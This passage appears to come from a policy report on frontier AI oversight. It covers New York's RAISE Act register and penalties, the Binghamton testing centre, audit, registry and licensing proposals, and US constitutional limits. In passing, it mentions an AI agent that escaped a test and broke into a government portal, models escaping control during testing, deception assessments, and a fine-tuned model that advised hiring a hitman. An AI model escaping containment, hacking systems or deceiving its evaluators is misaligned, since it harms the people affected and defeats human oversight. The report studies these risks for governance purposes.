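The register will omit some powerful developers because the revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year. A company that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not have to register until 2028. It would still have to report critical safety incidents in 2027 as a frontier developer, but no one would have to tell the office that the company existed.

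The office can ask for more than the statutory list, because the Act lets it design the form and decide what the statement must contain. The National Law Review describes registration as setting up access to an online portal, confirming that the user may act for the company, and submitting the required information. It mentions no questions about models or their uses. The Act also authorises the office to consider further reporting requirements, such as details of what followed an incident or copies of safety frameworks. Officials could perhaps use these powers to ask what a company plans to train, though a developer might object that this goes beyond what legislators intended.

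### Registration without permission

Developers may not operate without a filed statement, but section 1428 doesn't let the office approve a statement, attach conditions to it or refuse it, as a licensing law might. Whether a developer may operate therefore depends on its paperwork, not on how dangerous its model is.

DFS licenses insurers and can reject applicants, but New York's legislators did not give the new office a similar power over AI developers, or the power to shut down a model. Spangler reported that Hochul has said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch".

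### What it costs not to register

The state opened the portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January, according to The Paypers (2026). No company was publicly known to have registered by the end of November.

After giving notice and holding a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. For a company that stays off the register for a year and only just meets the revenue threshold:

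365 × $1,000 = $365,000

$365,000 ÷ $500 million ≈ 0.07 per cent of annual revenue

A company with $20 billion in sales would be fined less than 0.002 per cent of that amount. The office can also collect the company's unpaid share of the office's running costs, so a developer can't avoid that bill by failing to register.

The Attorney General can separately sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover the same violations as California's, including failure to send a required document. The National Law Review treats the daily fine as separate from these penalties. But the Act requires companies to send a disclosure statement and allows the daily fine on top of other penalties, so the Attorney General could argue that a company that never registered also owes up to $1 million. On that reading, the company would owe at most $1,365,000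 for the first year, or about 0.27 per cent of revenue at the threshold.

A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would take action against companies that fail to register, The Paypers reported. Most large American developers will probably file anyway, since the form requires little information that would embarrass them. The law covers any frontier model that operates partly in New York, wherever its developer is based. Enforcement would be harder against a foreign developer with no office in the state, since a fine would have little effect on a company with no assets the state can reach.

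The federal government could also challenge the law. President Trump's December 2025 order created an AI Litigation Task Force to contest state laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. Spangler quotes a White House official as saying that the most restrictive states should not set national policy.

### The office that reads the filings

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will run the register and receive the reports. In September 2026 Hochul announced Marc Gilman as its deputy director and first full-time employee. He previously led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches the subject at Fordham University's law school. WRFA, a local radio station, reported that DFS specialists in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would join DIGIT in the following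 weeks and months. The state had not said how large the office would eventually be.

The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for implementing the Act, including its computer systems and staff, according to the news site Finance.ua. This is about a seventh of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the computing cost of a single training run at the law's threshold. The Act requires large developers to pay for the office in proportionate shares but doesn't specify the proportion. If six companies divided $10.4 million equally, each would owe about $1.7 million a year, nearly five times the maximum annual fine for not registering.

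The number of documents should be manageable. Federal officials expected their 2024 rule to cover at most 15 companies. If that many registered in New York and each sent four summaries a year, the office would receive 60, little more than one a week. China's internet regulator was accepting more than 60 services a month by autumn 2026. Anyone may report a suspected incident, which could add many more documents, but DIGIT does not have to review reports from the public.

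Understanding the documents will be harder. Suppose a company reports in a summary that its internal coding agent scored 40 per cent on a hacking test, up from 25 per cent three months earlier. A compliance lawyer can confirm that the company sent the summary on time, but to judge whether the increase matters, the office needs someone who knows how difficult the test is, how many attempts the agent had and what tools it could use. One specialist could do this for 60 summaries a year, if the state can hire one at a government salary.

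Even a well-staffed office would have limited means of checking the answers. The Act requires DIGIT to review incident reports but doesn't give it the right to inspect a company's computers or test its models. New York is trying to get independent evidence from a research centre instead.

### The testing centre at Binghamton

Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research on the day the portal opened. The center is based at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), and will bring together more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their own institutions. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University will lead it for now.

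The centre had been in preparation since January, when the state announced $25 million of public money and a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) calls the donation the largest academic gift in the university's history. The centre's researchers will use Empire AI, a $500 million computing partnership between the state and private donors and institutions. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that they will examine whether AI systems are secure, and whether people can manipulate them or get dangerous results from them. The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, The Paypers reports.

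The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Yet Hochul said at the launch that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre early access, model weights or full test results. Companies could offer these voluntarily, as the June 2026 federal order invites them to do for officials in Washington.

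The centre's tests on public models could still expose a misleading report, though they are better at catching understatement than at confirming that a developer's figures are right. Suppose a developer's transparency report says that its model solved 20 out of 100 hacking tasks, and the public version solves 35 when the centre runs the same tasks. The company may have understated the danger, and the Attorney General could ask whether it had misled the public. A score of only 5 would prove much less, because the company may have tested a version without safeguards, while the public version refused most of the tasks.

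DIGIT could help the centre by passing on confidential reports. The Act lets it share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other "governmental entities", which might include a centre at a state university. Sharing them with the centre's scientists at private universities such as Columbia would be harder to justify, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

### Audits in Illinois

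An auditor inside the company could see much of what the Binghamton researchers can't. The Paypers reports that Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits of safety compliance. It gives the start of 2027 as the law's effective date but no separate date for the first audits. Legislators sometimes allow extra time for audits. The ones that California dropped from SB 53, for example, would have begun four years after the rest of the law.

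A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised. Suppose a developer's framework says that outside biologists will test every new model before release. The developer releases three models in a year, and the auditor finds records of the biologists' tests for only two. Without an audit, the public and the Binghamton centre probably wouldn't discover the missing records, because the third model's transparency report might describe outside testing in general terms.

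An audit of this kind reveals less about whether the promises were adequate. A company whose framework commits it to a single short test could pass every year. To judge whether such a framework is adequate, auditors would need a minimum standard, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not set. The advisers Newsom appointed in California have recommended baseline safety standards, which would also give auditors firmer requirements to check.

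A state that wants audits to inform its regulators has to require companies to file the results, or at least to report serious failures. The White House accord gives officials no right to read the auditors' findings. A state also has to consider who pays the auditors. An auditor who relies on a few large developers for work may hesitate to criticise one of them, because the country has perhaps 15 possible clients and losing one would damage the auditor's business.

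A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would also require independent, state-licensed audits and give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Licensing would let the state exclude auditors who are unqualified or too close to the companies they check. The proposal could also limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

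## Licences and model registries: proposals for filing before training

New York's register will list companies but not their models, and the state can't refuse to register a company. Several proposals since 2023 would go further. A model registry would record how a developer built and tested each advanced model, while a licensing system would let officials refuse permission to train or release one. No American government has adopted either, and the leading registry designs would let a developer finish training before filing anything.

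### The 2023 call for a national registry

In July 2023 the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Tino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of the largest AI models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that a state can't regulate what it doesn't know about, so it requires people and things to be identified before they can take part in legal life. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames, and early states mapped land to tax it. Today the United States requires cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings to be registered.

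Hadfield thinks AI used to fit this system well enough. A bank that used software to judge loan applications was already known to the authorities, and the software had one purpose. A large language model has no fixed use, and even its developer can't fully predict its behaviour. It is also harder to study from outside than a car, which officials can buy and take apart.

Under the 2023 proposal, developers would have to register an advanced model to deploy it in the country. They would disclose the model's training compute, its number of parameters, and the amount, nature and sources of its training data. They would also report the safety tests they had run and what they knew about the model's capabilities and risks. Only the government would see this information, and developers could face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent entries. Developers would not have to run any particular test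 or meet any standard.

The threshold would start just above GPT-4, the largest model available at the time. Hadfield says it marks the limit of the government's knowledge, which may not be where danger begins.

Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country. This would give developers a reason to register, including foreign developers that the US might be unable to fine. It would also let officials stop the use of a dangerous model. For example, if one developer reported that its model could disable hospital networks, and a rival had never tested its own model for this, officials could suspend both registrations, and customers would have to stop using both models. For this to work quickly, a customer's software might need to check the registration every time it called the model.

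The power to suspend makes this registry closer to a licensing system than New York's is. But a customer check can't cover a developer's internal use of its own models, because there is no customer.

Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents, so that anyone harmed by one could find the person or company responsible. Registration might have let the Australian government trace the agent in its portal sooner than 84 days after the break-in. That assumes the agent carried its identification, which is doubtful for one that had got out of a test.

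### A registry in detail

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a detailed design. Hadfield was one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. The table lists the main fields the paper recommends and what an official might learn from each.

| What the developer would file | What an official could learn |
|---|---|
| Company details, emergency contacts and the model's market status | Whom to call, and whether the model is still on sale |
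| Number of parameters, amount of training data, and training compute, including later retraining | Roughly how capable the model is likely to be |
| Type and source of the training data | Whether the developer used, say, genetic sequences |
| Outline of the model's architecture and hardware | How the developer built it |
| Security standards | How hard the model would be to steal |
| Which parts of the model are public | Whether the developer could still withdraw it |
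| Tests and their results | Which hazards the developer has looked for |
| Description of the model's functions | What the model is for |
| Monitoring after release | Whether the developer would notice misuse |

This form would show the same official both a model's purpose and its known hazards, which neither the European register nor New York's does. Its weakness is the row on tests. McKernon and colleagues want developers to report information they already have, so a developer that ran no biological tests could truthfully say so and still complete its entry.

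A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- more than 10^26 operations of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word);
- at least 10^12 parameters active while it runs;
- at least 10^23 operations, if its training data mainly concerned a high-risk field, or if tests showed that it made dangerous work in that field easier.

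The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself. McKernon and colleagues chose the numbers to exclude every model released before 2024 and expected to revise them.

To limit paperwork, a developer could register related models as a family. A new version would need a full entry only if its size, data or compute exceeded that of the family's most capable member by some margin, such as 20 per cent. Otherwise the developer would just add its name. Read literally, this rule would let large increases build up without a full entry. If each version uses 15 per cent more compute than the last, none needs a full entry, yet the fifth new version uses twice as much as the original (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). Comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry would close this gap. McKernon and colleagues instead limit this growth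 by requiring a new family for any model deployed more than two years after the first registration.

Developers would review their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought that the quarterly notices in the since-withdrawn federal rule would burden companies without revealing much more about safety. However, their schedule has no equivalent to that rule's six-month look-ahead.

McKernon and colleagues proposed that developers register a model before deploying it publicly. They considered requiring registration earlier. In the United States, drug companies must register before clinical trials, pesticide makers before manufacture, and nuclear operators from the design stage. They decided against it because a developer can't report test results before it has a model, and many experimental models never reach the public. They accepted that a model could do harm before deployment by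 escaping control during tests or by leaking. The attack on Hugging Face two years later was this kind of case, and their design would not have required the developer to register an unreleased model involved in such an attack.

They also decided against licensing because tests for dangerous capabilities and standards for cybersecurity were too immature to be the basis for deciding who may release a model. A registry could supply the evidence for a licensing system later.

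### Why some want filings before training

*The Closing Window* explains why it may be too late to intervene once a model is released. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The largest openly available models are about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, so a developer that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove it had done so. Officials have their best chance to intervene while the model still needs a large data centre.

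The paper proposes compulsory reports of capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI chips, but no licence for now. The chip reports would serve the same purpose as the cluster reports in the withdrawn federal rule. The paper also proposes protecting whistleblowers, and suggests outside audits, resident inspectors and interviews with staff as further options.

The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its proposed policies aim to preserve governments' ability to halt frontier development. A government with more modest aims could still use the reports. The paper concedes, though, that existing tests often miss important capabilities and that officials would struggle to translate scores into a level of risk. Officials would get information earlier but might not know how to interpret it.

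### Licensing proposals and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Licensing was popular in Washington in 2023. According to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a new agency to license advanced AI systems. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted "an agency that issues a license and can take it away". He and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a commission to license dominant technology platforms. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that combined licensing with registration, audits and public disclosure.

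Two years later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy but no licence. Anyone developing a system with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part from when they took steps to start training. The department could demand materials including the system's code and weights. A developer that didn't comply could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's daily fine for failing to register.

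Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), said developers would have to submit information before deploying a system. The bill itself only requires them to supply information "on request". It doesn't require developers to announce training runs, and it doesn't let the department refuse a release because of poor test results, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test. The ban also covers only access outside the company, so a developer that was breaking the law could continue to use its system internally.

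The programme would nevertheless collect much better evidence than a form could. Officials would test models themselves, using testers as skilled as real attackers, and assess the likelihood of loss of control or deception even if no one had been hurt. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements it recommended. MIRI, in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), welcomed the bill as a foundation for later controls.

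The programme's threshold would be hard to update, because a new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. In about two years at the slower rate, or seven months at the faster one, a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today, and the new model would be outside the programme.

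The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to the U.S. Congress record. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The House Speaker signalled that the chamber would not act on AI before the November election, and no vote was publicly known by early December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

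Other proposals have moved closer to a licence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were considering a power to block the release of models judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in court. This power would depend more on early filings than a licence, which keeps a model unreleased until officials approve it, because the model would go out unless officials acted in time. As of mid-September, no draft text had appeared.

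*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that another Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. A bill from Hawley and Murphy would punish developers who failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Kolt and colleagues identified a disincentive to test, and this bill could add to it, because a filed test score would be good evidence of what the developer knew.

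Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, which mostly happens inside companies. But Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes most legislation needs, and President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax.

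### What a licence could draw out

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines what it calls approval regulation, in which a developer must demonstrate safety before it gets permission to proceed. It considers requiring approval for training a model, releasing its weights, and giving customers access to it on the developer's own servers. It draws on aviation, medicine and nuclear power. Aircraft makers need one certificate for a design and another to manufacture copies. Drug companies deal with the regulator at each stage of development, and nuclear operators need permission to build and permission to run.

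| Proposal | When the developer must file | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 call for a registry | Before deployment | Penalise false or incomplete entries; suspend a registration |
| McKernon and colleagues' registry | Before public release, then twice a year | Fine the developer; penalise customers who use unregistered models |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | On request, once training is being prepared | Test the model; fine a developer that doesn't cooperate |
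| Approval regulation | Before training, release or customer access | Refuse permission |

Licensing could produce answers that a registry would not. Suppose a developer must report whether its model helps untrained people make a dangerous virus, but it has not checked. In McKernon and colleagues' registry, "not tested" is a complete answer. A licensing office could return the application and keep the model off the market until the developer ran the test. The developer would lose sales during the delay, so it would have good reason to answer. China's regulator already has this kind of leverage over chatbots, but mostly uses it to control content.

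An application to train could also turn a developer's plans into commitments. It might state the model's purpose, its expected compute, its security measures, and the points at which training would pause for tests. If the permit required a hacking test at 3 × 10^25 operations, officials could later ask for the result. The application would give them advance notice of the model and a document to compare with what the company did.

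### What it could not draw out

Some hazards are unknown to the developer before training. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of insecure computer code. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as telling an unhappy spouse to hire a hitman. An honest applicant would have described the code in the filing but would not have known to mention the harmful advice.

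Rare failures are also easy to miss. In an invented example, a model takes a dangerous action once in every 10,000 tasks, and its developer tests it on 1,000:

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90

The developer has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous action and truthfully reporting none. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will take about 100 dangerous actions daily. More tests would help, but only if the developer's tasks resembled the customers'.

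This problem is worst before training, when an application can describe the developer's precautions but not the model's behaviour. Mark and Scher say that approval regulation would require developers to present a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe to release, before development begins. That case would have to rely on predictions, and Hadfield points out that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will emerge as models grow. Drug companies, by contrast, can draw on established biology and chemistry. A permit to train would therefore have to be provisional, with a second decision once there were results.

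Licensing could also discourage testing. An applicant would run the tests on the official list, but looking for other hazards could only delay its permit. Officials might have to test for some of those other hazards themselves.

### Objections to disclosure, registration and licensing

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that any of these schemes would work as simply as its supporters hope. They ask whether a rule would reduce the harm it targets and whether a government could carry it out. One co-author, Cuéllar, had helped to write the 2023 call for a registry.

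One objection to disclosure rules is that they may demand information nobody can collect. For example, a developer can't list every use that customers will find for a general-purpose model. McKernon and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for facts the developer already has. Developers can therefore complete the form, but it leaves out whatever they haven't investigated.

Guha and colleagues also warn that agencies need expertise to know what to ask for and to check the answers. Hadfield replies that government would acquire this expertise through a registry, by hiring people to read the entries. This seems right over several years, but it doesn't help the first officials. New York's office began with one full-time employee, a compliance specialist.

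Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed another answer, called regulatory markets. Government would set an outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Private firms would compete to design the tests, and developers would choose a firm and follow its requirements. The firms would need the licence, and could lose it if their methods failed. Officials would still need to know enough to spot a lenient firm, since developers would be tempted to choose one.

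Small developers may find the burden of disclosure disproportionate. A high threshold largely answers this objection for general models, because only rich companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The objection is stronger for models in high-risk fields, where the threshold is 10^23 operations and a university laboratory without compliance staff might have to file. A shorter form for such laboratories would be sensible.

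Guha and colleagues doubt that registration criteria correspond to risk. They compared a study in which chatbots gave students pointers towards pandemic viruses with what Wikipedia offers, and found the pointers substantially similar. They also cite a small specialised model that generated 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, which a rule about large language models would have missed. Hadfield replies that the threshold shows where government needs to learn more, so it need not coincide with danger. That is a good defence of a registry for large models, but a model small enough to run on one laboratory's server would probably fall below even the lower threshold. The Wikipedia comparison is also old, since it used 2023 chatbots.

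A registry might also receive too many entries, or too few if developers evade it, and several agencies might claim the same jurisdiction. Registering models by family would reduce the number of entries, and if customers checked for registration, developers who evaded it would find it harder to sell their models. Neither measure would help agencies coordinate, and Stanford HAI warns that a new AI regulator could duplicate or contradict existing ones.

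Registration could also undermine independent evaluation if outside researchers had to register before modifying and testing a published model, or lost access to unregistered ones. An exemption for research would solve most of this problem, but developers might then call their own work research, as companies already have an incentive to do under the European exemption.

The hardest technical problem in licensing is writing a standard that doesn't depend on how people use the model. A drug regulator can ask whether a medicine treats a disease at an acceptable risk, but there is no equivalent question for a language model. A government could limit the licence to a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, without making any claim about the model's general safety. Even then it would need tests that experts trust, which McKernon and colleagues thought did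 not yet exist. Stanford HAI adds that setting up the agency and its standards could take years.

The final objection is that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. If an application cost $5 million, it would take 0.025 per cent of annual revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 5 per cent at one with $100 million. A threshold exempts small firms only until they train a model large enough to compete. Altman's support for licensing did little to ease this concern. The government could charge fees in proportion to revenue and offer free testing, but a delay of several months would still hurt a newcomer more than an established company with other products to sell.

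In the Stanford HAI brief, Guha and colleagues prefer reports of harmful events and outside audits under government oversight. Officials could learn about risks through both without a large new agency, but would not get notice of a planned training run.

### Koonin's sceptical case

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, makes a broader objection in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He accepts that governments can regulate AI use within their borders but doubts that they can restrain its development worldwide. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count materials, but AI models are files that people can copy in seconds, and a training run on rented computers looks much like weather forecasting. He expects countries to cheat on any agreement that reduces their military or economic power, and the benefits of AI in medicine and industry to make restraint unpopular.

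He also thinks domestic supervisors have little leverage over developers. A bank needs a charter and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model.

Training a frontier model is easier to detect than Koonin suggests. He writes that a bedroom can be a laboratory, but frontier training still takes thousands of chips, and *The Closing Window* notes that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Better algorithms, or ways to spread training over many small sites, could prove him right later. Customer checks would also weaken companies' threat to move abroad, because a company that left would still need to register to sell in the United States.

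Koonin would require frontier developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them in confidence to a designated government body. Officials would stay in continuous contact with the company, like bank examiners, and could require changes before a problem became a crisis. He prefers this to approval before release, which he thinks implies an ability to stop AI that governments lack. He also warns that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater". A registry would run the same risk if officials counted completed entries and never questioned the contents.

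### Constitutional limits in the United States

A licensing law could be challenged on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think that courts would probably protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The closest precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program that its author could not publish without a government licence. A district court agreed that source code, which programmers read, can be speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that a machine runs. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question remains open.

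Even if releasing a model counted as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licence with adequate procedures. They distinguish it from an outright ban on publishing research, which the government could defend only by proving a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The Supreme Court set out such procedures for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring quick decisions, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor that a film was unprotected. If courts applied all of these requirements to AI, officials would have to prove that a model was dangerous, and the licence would lose much of its power to make developers prove that their models were safe.

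Compelled disclosure raises a different problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Since *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, courts have been fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. A training compute figure should fit that description, but a requirement that a company give its opinion of how much harm its model might do is harder to defend.

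Two rulings from 2024 suggest how courts might treat mandatory filings. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court stopped California from requiring online companies to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The companies would have given the reports to the state on request, so a court may block a filing requirement even if the filings are not public. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and extremism. Both laws concerned judgements about what other people say online. A court might be more sympathetic to a required report on whether a model can help make a nerve agent, because that is closer to a product's safety record.

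A more direct test is the lawsuit xAI filed in December 2025 against California's law on AI training data. The law requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used, and xAI argues that this exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A registry would collect similar information but keep it confidential, which should weaken the trade-secret argument more than the speech argument.

A federal licence would also need clear authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are reluctant to let an agency claim sweeping new powers from an old or vague statute. Mark and Scher therefore think that approval regulation would require a new law. The agency would then have to write its rules, a process that can take longer than the gap between two generations of models. They see little risk from the constitutional right to due process, but they advise lawmakers to specify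 what a developer is entitled to and from when. A company that had spent $70 million on computing under a training permit might argue that it had earned the right to release the model, so lawmakers would need to settle that question before the permit was issued.
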